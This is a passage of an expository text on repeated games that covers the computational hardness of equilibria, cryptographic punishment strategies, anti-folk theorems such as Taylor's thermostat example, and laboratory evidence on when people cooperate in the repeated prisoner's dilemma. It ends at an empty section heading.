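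In a network of four nodes where five of the six possible pairs are linked, three colours are enough, because the two unlinked nodes can share one. Ann and Bob can agree on a colouring and each name a random node with its colour. They never contradict each other, so Cal gets 1 only by guessing right, which happens a quarter of the time. They cannot lower Cal's chance further, because each of them must name some node with probability at least 1/4.

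If all six pairs are linked, three colours are not enough, and Cal can always get at least 1/4 + 1/48, or about 0.27:

1. If Ann or Bob names some node with at least this probability, Cal guesses that node.
2. Otherwise each of them names every node at least one time in six. Because no colouring works, they then contradict each other at least one time in 36.
3. Cal guesses Bob's node at random and is right a quarter of the time. When the guess is wrong, a contradiction can still bring the payoff of 1, which adds at least 3/4 × 1/36 = 1/48.

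Anyone who knew Cal's minmax payoff precisely enough could therefore tell whether the network has a colouring. With n nodes, the payoff is either exactly 1/n or at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). For 100 nodes, it is either 0.01 or at least about 0.01003.

Hansen and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-hard even for rougher estimates, where the permitted error shrinks only as a tiny power of the game's size. For a fixed error, such as 0.01, they give an algorithm that is slower than polynomial but far faster than trying every possibility, and they leave open whether a polynomial one exists. They also show that the calculation is feasible if the player being punished has only a few actions, however many the punishers have.

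The players can avoid these calculations by not using minmax punishments. They could play an equilibrium of the stage game in every round, which requires no threats, or use a milder punishment that is easier to find. A proof that finding an equilibrium of the repeated game is hard must therefore rule out every such shortcut.

### An onlooker who profits from mistakes

Borgs and colleagues do this by adding a player called the kibitzer, meaning an onlooker who gives unwanted advice. In each round, the kibitzer names one of the original players and an alternative action for that player. If the alternative would have earned more than the player's actual choice, the player pays the kibitzer the difference. If it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. These transfers replace the payoffs of the original game, so nobody else gains or loses anything in that round.

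Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and Ann wins 1 from Bob if the coins match and loses 1 to him if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time at random. If Ann shows heads 70% of the time and Bob still shows heads half the time, the kibitzer can name Bob and tails. Bob would average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per round by always showing tails, compared with his actual average of 0, so the kibitzer earns the difference of 0.4.

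Bob could respond by always showing tails, but then the kibitzer would name Ann instead. She would lose 0.4 per round in the original game but could win 1 by always showing tails, so the kibitzer would earn the difference, 1.4. The kibitzer has nothing to gain only when both players show heads and tails with equal probability.

A threat cannot persuade the kibitzer to ignore such an opportunity here, as it might in an ordinary repeated game. Ann and Bob can each secure at least 0 by playing a best reply to the other's probabilities, because the kibitzer then cannot name anything better. The kibitzer can also secure 0 by naming Ann and choosing an alternative with the same probabilities that she uses. The three players' payoffs always add up to 0, so each must average exactly 0 in every equilibrium.

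Suppose that an equilibrium of the repeated game had Ann showing heads 70% of the time in some round that the players might reach. The kibitzer could take the profit in that round and secure 0 in every later one, which would bring the kibitzer's average above 0. The players' strategies would then not be an equilibrium after all. Ann and Bob must therefore play an equilibrium of matching pennies in every round, whatever δ is.

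The same construction works for any game. A fast algorithm for finding equilibria of three-player repeated games would therefore also find equilibria of one-shot two-player games, a PPAD-hard problem. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) reports that finding an exact equilibrium of a one-shot game with three or more players appears to be strictly harder than any problem in PPAD, and the kibitzer construction extends this to repeated games with four players.

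Approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by deviating, are harder to handle because Ann and Bob may play badly in a few rounds, as long as this earns the kibitzer little on average. Borgs and colleagues therefore simulate the strategies for about 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or a hundred at δ = 0.99, with the kibitzer always naming the most profitable alternative. In each round they check whether Ann and Bob are close to an equilibrium. If nobody can gain more than 0.00125 per round in the repeated game, at least half of all simulations find a pair of mixed actions from which neither Ann nor Bob could gain more than 0.01 by deviating. If one simulation fails, they run another.

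### What the proof covers

The journal version, *The myth of the Folk Theorem* (2010), states the main result for games with three players, n actions each and payoffs of −1, 0 or 1. Finding even an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game is PPAD-hard under randomised reductions, meaning that the translation from one problem to the other uses random draws, as the simulations do. The result requires the permitted error to shrink as a power of n. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* describes a stronger conjecture about PPAD, under which no polynomial-time algorithm can find equilibria of two-player games played once to within some constant error. The simulations would then extend that hardness to repeated games.

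This result concerns the worst case. No fast algorithm works for all three-player games, unless PPAD is easier than most computer scientists believe, but a particular game may still be easy to solve. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal each choose one action per round and receive the average of their payoffs from the running prisoner's dilemma against the other two. If all cooperate, each gets 3. A lone defector gets 5, and if all defect, each gets 1. Mutual defection is an obvious equilibrium of the stage game, and the threat to return to it sustains full cooperation when δ ≥ 1/2, as with two players.

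Many social dilemmas have an obvious threat of this kind. The hardness result matters when nobody can see what the stage game's equilibrium is.

The result also does not show that players must settle for inefficient outcomes. In the kibitzer game every outcome is efficient, because whatever one player gains another loses. Borgs and colleagues reject the common belief that the folk theorem makes equilibria of repeated games easy to play. They do not dispute the theorem itself, which is about the payoffs patient players can sustain.

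One can object that the folk theorem barely applies to the kibitzer game. The theorem guarantees equilibria for payoffs that give every player more than their minmax payoff. Here every player's minmax payoff is 0 and the payoffs always add up to 0, so no outcome gives everyone more than 0. The only payoffs that give each player at least 0 are 0 for everyone.

Borgs and colleagues answer this in a footnote. They give every player the option of reducing each opponent's payoff by a small amount without lowering their own. If the amount is 0.002, any two players can together reduce the third's payoff by 0.004, so the minmax payoffs fall to −0.004. Payoffs of 0 for everyone are now strictly better than minmax, and the folk theorem applies. These reductions are small enough that the argument still works for finding an equilibrium of the original game with an error of 0.01.

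Very patient players could use these small threats to stop the kibitzer from exploiting an occasional bad round, but not from exploiting most rounds, because a kibitzer who always named the best alternative would lose at most 0.004 per round to the reductions. The repair therefore formally answers the objection, but players in the hard games still gain almost nothing by cooperating, whereas in the running game cooperation gives three times the payoff of mutual defection.

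The hardness result for repeated games also leaves open symmetric games, in which all players are in the same position, as they are in most textbook social dilemmas. Borgs and colleagues prove that minmax payoffs remain NP-hard to approximate in symmetric three-player games. They only conjecture that finding an equilibrium of the repeated game is also hard, since the kibitzer's special role makes their construction asymmetric.

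The hardness result also limits what general-purpose learning algorithms can achieve. If a fast algorithm were always a best reply to itself in three-player repeated games, running it would compute an equilibrium. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) proves a related result about two learners facing a third player who adapts to them. Unless a randomised algorithm can solve all PPAD problems in polynomial time, no pair of fast learning algorithms can limit the third player, in every game, to a benchmark based on what players could achieve with shared random advice.

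### Tossing a coin in secret

The guards could hold Cal to 1/2 instead of 3/4 if they shared a coin flip. Kontogiannis and Spirakis proposed in 2008 that punishers be allowed to correlate their actions in this way. Andersen and Conitzer explain in *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games* (2013) that linear programming can then find the harshest punishment. It chooses one probability for each combination of the punishers' actions, so the problem contains no products of separate probabilities.

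A shared coin also weakens the kibitzer. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose A or B and get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If both choose according to a coin flip that only they can see, they always match. Any action the kibitzer names would match only half the time, so the kibitzer loses 0.5 per round. If Ann and Bob chose independently, the kibitzer could always secure 0 by copying one player's probabilities, but this fails when the coin correlates their choices.

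This avoids the hardness result by changing the problem, because the punishers need a shared source of randomness that their victim cannot see. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013; journal version 2019), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, show how the punishers can create one using only their moves in the game. The paper assumes that players have limited computing power, that they can remember private information from earlier rounds, and that secure public-key encryption exists. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can read it.

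As long as everyone keeps to the plan, the players repeat a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose Cal deviates. Ann and Bob then proceed as follows:

1. Ann generates a public key and a secret key. She spells out the public key in her moves, using the left door for 0 and the right door for 1.
2. Bob picks a random number, encrypts it with Ann's public key and spells out the result in the same way.
3. Ann decrypts the number. Cal has seen every move but cannot work it out.
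4. In each later round, Ann and Bob feed the number and the round into a function whose output looks random to anyone who does not know the number. Both get the same output, so they go to the same door.

Cal now escapes only about half the time. The algorithm finds the fixed sequence and the punishments by linear programming, so it runs in polynomial time. It works for any fixed number of players and for larger groups in which each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours.

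Halpern and colleagues accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but dispute its conclusion. In that proof, players choose their probabilities using only the public history, and a deviator may use any strategy, however much computing it takes. A kibitzer with unlimited computing power could break the encryption, predict every move of the punishers and profit in every round. If the kibitzer is limited to polynomial-time computation, as the other players are, it cannot break the encryption. People who worry that equilibria are hard to compute presumably have players with limited computing power in mind, so it is reasonable to limit deviators in the same way.

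These strategies require patient players. Cal may do well while Ann and Bob exchange keys, and this gain makes the strategies only an approximate equilibrium. Suppose the exchange takes 5,000 rounds, Cal can get at most 1 above minmax in each, and the permitted error is 0.01. The proof then requires a relationship with at least 1.5 million expected rounds. Three neighbours could not interact that many times, though computer programs that trade thousands of times a second could.

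The threat also has to be credible, since punishing forever may hurt the punishers. Halpern and colleagues therefore give a second version in which the players punish for a limited time and then return to the original sequence. The players also generate new keys after each deviation. Once a public key is known, some program will contain the matching secret by chance, so the players must not rely on any one key for long.

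Taking turns is a simpler way to avoid the problem. *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (2010) gives an efficient algorithm for finding approximate equilibria of repeated games with alternating moves and any number of players. The punishers can coordinate without a secret coin because they see each other's latest moves before choosing their own.

### Punishments that are good enough

Andersen and Conitzer's method does not give the players shared coins or encryption, and it is not guaranteed to work for every game. They point out that a punishment only has to make deviation unprofitable, so the harshest one is often unnecessary. For each player, their algorithm picks a few random actions for each of the others, who punish that player by mixing evenly over those actions. It then calculates the most the punished player could still get. Finally, it searches for an outcome that gives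 every player at least as much as they would get when punished.

Suppose three players have 100 actions each and all payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 1. If each punisher mixes over 25 actions, the victim's average payoff is about 0.5 whatever the victim does. By Andersen and Conitzer's bound, the chance that every player can be held to 0.6 or less is above 99.8%. A random outcome gives all three players at least 0.6 with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, so the algorithm needs to check only about sixteen of the game's million outcomes on average.

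Real games are rarely this random, so Andersen and Conitzer also tested the method on a standard collection of game types. They ran it alongside linear programming and took whichever answer came first. With two players, the combined method was faster than linear programming alone on eight types of games and slower on ten, and the results for three players were similar. In the three-player games, the combined method found an equilibrium with independent punishments more than 80% of the time. Linear programming alone, which allows punishers to correlate, happened to find one about 40% of the time.

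The method does badly on zero-sum games. Players in these games have no payoff above minmax to lose, so a punishment that is even slightly too mild fails, and randomly chosen actions will almost never be exactly right. The kibitzer game is zero-sum, so the method's usual speed doesn't contradict the proof that no fast method always works. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperation gives each player 2 more than minmax, and even a punishment that left a defector with 2.9 per round would deter sufficiently patient players.

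## Coordination games in which repetition also sustains bad outcomes

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can let players do better than permanent defection. But the folk theorem covers every outcome above minmax, including some that are worse for everyone than playing the game only once. Players can get stuck in such an outcome even when they have no conflict of interest.

### A hundred thermostats

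Taylor (2023), in *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*, describes a hundred prisoners who each control a dial that goes from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of all the dials, and each prisoner's payoff in a ten-second round is minus the temperature. Turning one dial down by a degree cools the place by 0.01 degrees, whatever the others do. If there were only one round, everyone would therefore choose 30, which is also best for all of them.

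In the repeated game, the players can get stuck at 99. Everyone sets 99 until someone goes lower, and then everyone sets 100 in the next round. They keep setting 100 until there is a round in which nobody goes lower, and then they return to 99.

| | Temperature now | Temperature in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Normal round, all set 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Normal round, one person sets 30 | 98.31 | 100 |
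| Punishment round, all set 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Punishment round, one person sets 30 | 99.3 | 100 |

In a normal round, a person who sets 30 gains 0.69 degrees now and loses one degree in the next round, so deviating does not benefit them if δ ≥ 0.69. In a punishment round, the gain is 0.7 degrees and the loss is still one degree, because the punishment lasts another round. If no single deviation benefits a player after any history, no series of deviations does either. The strategies are therefore subgame perfect when δ is at least 0.7. Taylor assumes infinitely patient players.

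The punishment has to be temporary to be credible. *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"* retells the example with a threat to set 100 forever. This is still a Nash equilibrium for patient players, but a commenter on the post points out that it is not subgame perfect. Once the others are going to set 100 forever, a prisoner faces no further punishment and would rather set 30, which lowers the temperature to 99.3 degrees.

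This 99.3 is the minmax level, the highest temperature that the other 99 prisoners can force on someone who always sets 30. With one-round punishments, patient prisoners can sustain any constant temperature from 30 to just below 99.3. The best of these, 30, is already the outcome of a single round, so repetition only adds worse outcomes.

Players who are not infinitely patient may need harsher punishments to sustain cooperation, although these also make more bad equilibria possible. A character in Taylor's dialogue concludes that adding ways to punish is useless because it adds only bad equilibria. That is right for infinitely patient players in the prisoner's dilemma, who can already sustain cooperation by threatening to defect. If players of the running game can also walk away, which gives both 0, their minmax payoff falls from 1 to 0. They can now get stuck at 0, but cooperation requires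 only δ ≥ 2/5 instead of 1/2.

### Why the prisoners might not stay at 99

Many readers of Taylor's post asked why anyone would punish a person who had made everybody cooler. In the equilibrium, prisoners punish because failing to do so brings another round at 100. But this gives a prisoner a reason to obey only if all the others obey.

Two prisoners can do better than 99 degrees by acting together. If both always set 30, the temperature is at most 98.6, even if the other 98 punish them forever. At lower temperatures, more people must rebel together to gain. It takes three at 98 degrees and 29 at 80 degrees.

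*Milder temperature makes a hell stable* considers a single prisoner who sets 30 in every round, which may be enough to end the original equilibrium. The others are then supposed to set 100 forever, and since the punishment can't get any worse, each of them gains by setting 30 too. The post proposes a more robust version, in which the prescribed setting starts lower and rises by one degree for each person who deviated in the previous round. If it starts at 89 and ten people always set 30, it rises only to 99. One more deviation would raise it to 100, so a patient eleventh person has a reason to obey.

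The habit of punishing can also disappear unnoticed. A prisoner who always sets 99 and never punishes does as well as the others while nobody deviates, so such prisoners could become more common by chance, like the harmless mutants in the simulations with automata. Once fewer than 69 of the other 99 prisoners are willing to punish, anyone can set 30 forever and keep the temperature below 99 degrees.

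The hardest question is how the prisoners would ever arrive at 99, which the definition of an equilibrium does not explain. One comment suggests that the place might once have been freezing, so a high setting was useful and people punished those who refused to heat. The rule could then have persisted after it stopped being useful if nobody could discuss changing it. Another reader simulated agents that usually kept their strategy and otherwise tended to switch to more successful ones. The agents could adopt the punishing strategy, but in all ten runs every agent ended up setting 30.

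### Three players who cannot punish one another

Fudenberg and Maskin give a game with identical payoffs in which repetition cannot sustain the worst outcomes. Ann, Bob and Cal each choose A or B. If all three choose the same action, each gets 1; otherwise each gets 0. The minmax payoff is 0, because if Ann chooses A and Bob chooses B, Cal gets 0 whatever he does. But every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives each player an average of at least 1/4, at any δ below 1. The folk theorem, under which patient players could sustain any average above 0, however small, therefore fails here.

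The proof begins with a single round. Whatever probabilities the three players use, at least two of them each choose A with probability 1/2 or more, or at least two each choose B with that probability. The third player can choose that action and match both with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. So in every round some player could get at least 1/4 by replying well.

Now let w be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, or the limit that such payoffs approach. Take an equilibrium with average payoff v. In its first round, some player could get at least 1/4 by deviating. Whatever the response, play from then on must again be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so it gives that player at least w. Since the deviation must not pay,

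v ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw.

This holds for equilibria with v arbitrarily close to w, so w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw, and therefore w ≥ 1/4.

The players can reach this floor by each tossing a separate fair coin in every round, since all three then match a quarter of the time. If they could not randomise, the same proof would raise the floor to 1, because at least two of the three would choose the same action in any round and the third could match them.

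The usual punishments fail because all three players always get the same payoff. Suppose Bob and Cal are supposed to hold Ann to 0 by choosing different actions. If Ann chooses A, the one who was supposed to choose B can switch to A and give everyone 1. To deter this, the group would have to threaten that player with a lower payoff than Ann's punishment gives, and Ann would get that lower payoff too. Enforcing that threat would require a still worse one, and so on, which is impossible because payoffs have a lower limit.

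The folk theorem fails in this game, but players can still sustain the efficient outcome. If all three always choose A, each gets 1 in every round, and nobody gains by deviating, whatever the value of δ. In Radner, Myerson and Maskin's partnership game, by contrast, patient players cannot sustain efficient outcomes. In both games, these limits disappear if players do not discount at all. Any average payoff above 0 then becomes possible in the matching game, because players who care only about their long-run average lose nothing by carrying out a punishment that eventually ends.

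### How different the players' interests must be

Fudenberg and Maskin restored the theorem for three or more players by requiring the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. The payoffs in the matching game all lie on a line, so they have only one dimension. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, showed that a weaker condition is enough, namely that no two players have equivalent payoffs. Two players' payoffs are equivalent if one is always the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Such players rank all outcomes, and all gambles over outcomes, in the same way.

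Suppose three players divide a fixed total of 3 in each round. Once two players' shares are known, so is the third, so the payoffs have only two dimensions. But no two players have equivalent payoffs, and the group can give each one a separate punishment path:

| | Ann | Bob | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Ann deviates | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| After Bob deviates | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| After Cal deviates | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

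Each player gets less on their own punishment path than on anyone else's, so everyone has a reason to help punish the others. Abreu and colleagues prove that such paths exist whenever no two players have equivalent payoffs and nobody is indifferent among all outcomes.

The thermostat game violates this condition as completely as the matching game does, yet it has terrible equilibria because the prisoners can all minmax one another at once. If everyone sets 100, no prisoner can get the temperature below 99.3 alone. In the matching game, no combination of actions holds all three players to 0, because one of them can always get at least 1/4. Abreu and colleagues note that in symmetric games where the players can all minmax one another at once, the folk theorem holds even if their payoffs are identical.

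*The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Wen, 1994) covers both cases by replacing the minmax payoff with the "effective minmax". For each combination of actions, there is a highest payoff that the player, or anyone with equivalent payoffs, could secure for the player by deviating alone. The player's effective minmax is the lowest of these payoffs across all combinations. It is 1/4 in the matching game and −99.3 in the thermostat game. Patient players can sustain every feasible outcome that gives all of them more than their effective minmax, and no equilibrium gives anyone less.

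The floor of 1/4 depends on the players having exactly equivalent payoffs. Suppose each of the three players also gets 0.01 for choosing A. No two players now have equivalent payoffs, so the folk theorem applies again, and sufficiently patient players can get stuck with barely more than 0.01. But they would have to be very patient, because such small differences in payoff leave little room to reward or punish individual players. Repeating the proof with the extra payoff shows that the players must match in a discounted share of at least 1/4 − 0.01/(1 − δ) of the rounds. This bound is 15% at δ = 0.9 and reaches zero only at δ = 0.96.

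### Taking turns to choose

Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet. If both go to café A, each gets 2. If both go to café B, each gets 1, and if they miss each other, both get 0. When they choose at the same time, meeting at B forever is an equilibrium at every δ, because neither gains by going to A alone.

Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, show that this changes if the players move in turn. After the opening round, Ann can change her café only in odd rounds and Bob only in even ones. Each choice stays in place until that player's next turn. Three steps then rule out staying at B:

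1. Once both are at A, they stay there. Let w be the lowest average payoff that any subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them from such a point. Whoever moves next can stay at A, which gives 2 now and at least w afterwards. So w ≥ 2(1 − δ) + δw, which means w ≥ 2.
2. If Bob is at A and Ann is at B when her turn comes, she joins him at once, because that secures 2 in every round.
3. If both are at B, Bob can move to A on his turn. He gets 0 for one round until Ann joins him, and then 2 forever, an average of 2δ. Staying at B would give him 1, so he moves if δ is above 1/2.

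At δ = 0.9, moving first is worth 1.8 on average. Lagunoff and Matsui find that patient players choose A even in the opening round, the only one in which both choose at once. The crucial first step of the argument fails when moves are simultaneous, because Ann can't secure 2 by staying at A if Bob might leave in the same round.

Bob could still try to punish Ann for staying at A by going to B later. But he would suffer as much as she does, so only the threat of an even worse punishment would make him do it. As in the matching game, each threat would have to be backed by a worse one, without end. Here, however, the argument rules out every outcome except the best one.

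The theorem holds for any number of players, and also if they move at random times, as long as no two ever move at once. So if Taylor's prisoners could adjust their dials only one at a time and were patient enough, they would end up at 30 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The result requires the players' interests to coincide. Prajit Dutta's 1995 folk theorem for games whose situation changes over time covers two-player games with alternating moves if the payoffs have two dimensions, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. Yoon extended the folk theorem to games in which players move at different times, provided no two players have equivalent payoffs. So if Bob gets 1.01 instead of 1 when they meet at B, very patient players can get stuck there again. The argument also fails if players do not discount at all, because each punishment in the chain then need not be worse than the last by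 any fixed amount.

But at a given level of patience, small differences in interest do not matter much. Matsui and Lagunoff (2001), in *Are "Anti-Folk Theorems" in repeated games nongeneric?*, fix a δ close to 1 and then change the payoffs slightly. If the change is small enough, every equilibrium still gives the players nearly the best payoff. The folk theorem instead fixes the payoffs and lets δ rise towards 1. For two real partners, Matsui and Lagunoff's result is the better guide if their interests are closer to identical than their δ is to 1. Otherwise the folk theorem is.

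Players who agree only on which outcome is best may do better if they are less patient. Suppose one outcome gives both players 10, the lowest payoff for each is 0, and neither can get more than 3 in any other outcome. With alternating moves, Lagunoff and Matsui's conditions guarantee the best outcome for δ between 0.3 and about 0.51. Such players are patient enough to accept one bad round to reach it, but too impatient to give up 10 now for fear of a later punishment. With a much lower δ, they can get stuck in any equilibrium of the stage game where deviating would immediately lower their payoff. With δ close enough to 1, the folk theorem applies again if the set of feasible payoffs is two-dimensional.

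### Learning where to meet

Repetition can also help players who want the same thing but don't know how to achieve it. Suppose Ann and Bob get separated in a town with two identical meeting places and cannot communicate. Each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Each can only pick a place at random, so in a single round they meet half the time.

If Ann and Bob play repeatedly, they can pick at random until they meet and then keep going to the same place. They fail once on average before the first success. Their average payoff v satisfies v = 1/2 + δv/2, because after a failure they are back where they started, one round later. This gives v = 1/(2 − δ), which is 0.91 at δ = 0.9 and 0.99 at δ = 0.99. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies the best strategies for games like this, in which players use precedents to reach and maintain coordination, and shows that optimal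 play is consistent with subgame-perfect equilibrium. But Ann and Bob could also ignore the past and choose at random forever, which is another equilibrium and gives them only 1/2.

Patient players do better with three identical places than with two. *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) describes Haller and Crawford's solution for three places. In round one each player picks a place at random, and they meet with probability 1/3. If they miss each other, both go to the place neither of them chose, so they always meet from round two on. The expected number of misses is 2/3, and the average payoff is (1 + 2δ)/3, or 0.93 at δ = 0.9. With two places, each player also knows where the other went after a miss, but there is no third place to go to, and if both switch, they miss each other again.

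Goyal and Janssen object that even staying put after a success requires a convention. With two places, Ann and Bob could also agree to switch together after every round, and they would meet just as often. If Ann expects them to stay and Bob expects them to switch, they will miss each other. With three places this problem disappears, because after they have met at one, the other two still look alike, so they could not switch together without risking a miss.

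## Whether people and learning algorithms reach the efficient equilibrium

Two patient players who stay together and see each other's actions also have to coordinate. In the running game with δ above 1/2, steady cooperation and permanent defection are both equilibria, and both players do better under cooperation. But a player who tries to cooperate with a defector does worse than one who defects from the start, so whether cooperation is worth trying depends on what each player expects the other to do.

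### How confident a cooperator must be

Suppose each player considers only grim trigger and constant defection. At δ = 0.75, a partnership lasts four rounds on average, and the row player can expect these total payoffs:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 12 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 8 | 4 |

Grim trigger gains 4 over constant defection if the partner also plays it and loses 1 if the partner defects. It is therefore the better choice for a player who believes the partner is at least 20% likely to cooperate.

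For other values of δ, let p be the probability that the partner plays grim trigger. The gain is then (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ), and the loss is still 1 because it comes from a single round of being exploited. Grim trigger is at least as good if

p × (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − p,

which simplifies to

p ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

At δ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1. Cooperation is then an equilibrium, but a player with any doubt about the partner should defect. The required belief falls to 50% at δ = 0.6, 20% at 0.75 and about 6% at 0.9. Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant when the required belief is at most 50%, so that a player who considers both strategies equally likely would cooperate. In the running game, cooperation is risk dominant when δ is at least 0.6.

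The grim-trigger threshold of 1/2 leaves out this risk because it assumes that players are certain of each other's strategies. Nobody is exploited in a cooperative equilibrium, so the threshold doesn't depend on what an exploited cooperator gets. But if that payoff were −15 instead of 0, one round of exploitation would mean a loss of 16, and the required belief at δ = 0.75 would rise from 20% to 80%. Cooperation would still be an equilibrium for any δ of at least 1/2.

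The results are the same if the cooperative strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous action. Tit-for-tat leads to the same play as grim trigger, both against itself and against constant defection.

### What students learned over dozens of partnerships

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) studied how 266 New York University students played the repeated prisoner's dilemma as they gained experience. When one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 50 points and the cooperator got 12. Mutual defection gave each player 25 points, and mutual cooperation gave each 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session. After each round, the partnership continued with a probability of 1/2 in some sessions and 3/4 in others. When it ended, the computer randomly paired the students again.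 Each student had 23 to 77 partnerships under the same conditions.

| δ | Points for mutual cooperation | Required belief | First-round cooperation, first partnership | First-round cooperation, all partnerships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | Not an equilibrium | 34% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
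| 0.75 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

Cooperation is an equilibrium in five of these six treatments, and in all five it also passes most tests of renegotiation. Yet in eight of the fifteen sessions with these treatments, fewer subjects cooperated at the start of their last partnership than at the start of their first.

Dal Bó and Fréchette compare how often players cooperated in the first round of partnerships that began in the first ten rounds of a session and of those that began in rounds 111 to 120, when players had more experience. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, the rate fell from 29% to 6%. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, the rate fell from 31% to 22%. Where it was also risk dominant, the rate rose from 47% to 71%.

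Comparing the required belief with the actual share of cooperators in the first partnership helps explain these changes. At δ = 0.5 with 40 points for mutual cooperation, 54% of subjects initially cooperated. This was below the 72% needed for cooperators to expect to earn as much as defectors, and cooperation declined. At δ = 0.75 with the same payoffs, only 37% initially cooperated, but this was above the required 27%, and cooperation grew.

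The exception is the treatment with δ = 0.5 and 48 points. There, 57% of subjects cooperated at first, well above the required 38%, but cooperation did not become established. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a model of how subjects updated their beliefs and used it to simulate up to 1,000 partnerships. In these simulations, cooperation in this treatment stayed around 40%. One possible reason is that half of all partnerships ended after a single round, where defecting always earns more than cooperating, so many subjects never saw the benefits of cooperating.

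Chance also influenced what subjects learned. They were more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so. In several treatments they were also more likely to cooperate after a long partnership, although its length was random and did not predict how long the next one would last.

### Existence of an equilibrium compared with risk

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016, published in 2018) is a survey that combines data from 15 papers. The data cover 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, and include some games that subjects played only once. The table shows the share of subjects who cooperated in the first round. The last column covers fewer people because fewer subjects reached a fifteenth partnership.

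| | 1st partnership | 7th partnership | 15th partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Both conditions seem to predict cooperation, but they overlap, since cooperation can be risk dominant only if it is an equilibrium. Separating them requires games in which cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2024) includes such games in a larger collection of 161 sessions, which excludes one-shot games. Averaged over all rounds, subjects cooperated 10.5% of the time when cooperation was not an equilibrium, 18.6% when it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and 53.6% when it was both, so most of the increase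 came with risk dominance.

In the pooled data, 114 subjects played a game equivalent to the running game at δ = 0.75, and 54% of them cooperated in the first round of their seventh partnership. In another experiment, 20 subjects played a game with the same δ and equivalent payoffs, except that an exploited cooperator got the equivalent of −15. None of them cooperated in that round. Cooperation is an equilibrium in both games, but the required belief is 20% in the first and 80% in the second.

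Even in some games where cooperation is risk dominant, most subjects defect. Cooperation also depends on how far the required belief lies below one half. Among games where cooperation is risk dominant, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that a required belief ten percentage points higher goes with about nine percentage points less cooperation in the seventh partnership and eleven less in the fifteenth. Where cooperation is not risk dominant, the required belief has no clear effect by the fifteenth partnership, perhaps because so few subjects cooperate anyway.

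### A threshold that includes the cost of being exploited

The same condition can also be stated as a threshold for δ. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, start from axioms about how the payoffs and δ should determine which equilibrium players choose. They show that only one threshold satisfies these axioms. With S for the payoff of an exploited cooperator and the other letters as before, it is

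δ* = [(T − R) + (P − S)]/(T − S).

In the running game, this is (2 + 1)/5 = 0.6, where 2 is the gain from cheating a cooperator and 1 is the loss from being cheated. At this value, the required belief is one half. The grim-trigger threshold leaves out the loss from being cheated and is always lower.

One of the axioms gives the two terms equal weight, so a reader who doubts that axiom has little reason to accept the threshold on theoretical grounds alone. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) gives the threshold a different basis. Above it, there is an equilibrium that survives small changes in the payoffs and small errors in what players observe. In this equilibrium, players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and randomise if only one of them cooperated.

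Averaged over all subjects, behaviour looks much like this. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder report that subjects cooperated 97% of the time after mutual cooperation, 5% after mutual defection, and about a third of the time after only one player had cooperated. But a population in which each person follows a definite rule can also produce such averages. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that five simple rules, including constant defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, perfectly account for 84% of play from the fifth partnership onward, counting only partnerships that lasted more than one round.

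The critical δ for cooperation may be different if players can communicate before choosing their strategies. Andres, an economist at the University of Potsdam, derives a new threshold for this case. In laboratory experiments, cooperation followed this threshold where it differed from the usual ones.

### Why similar groups can end up far apart

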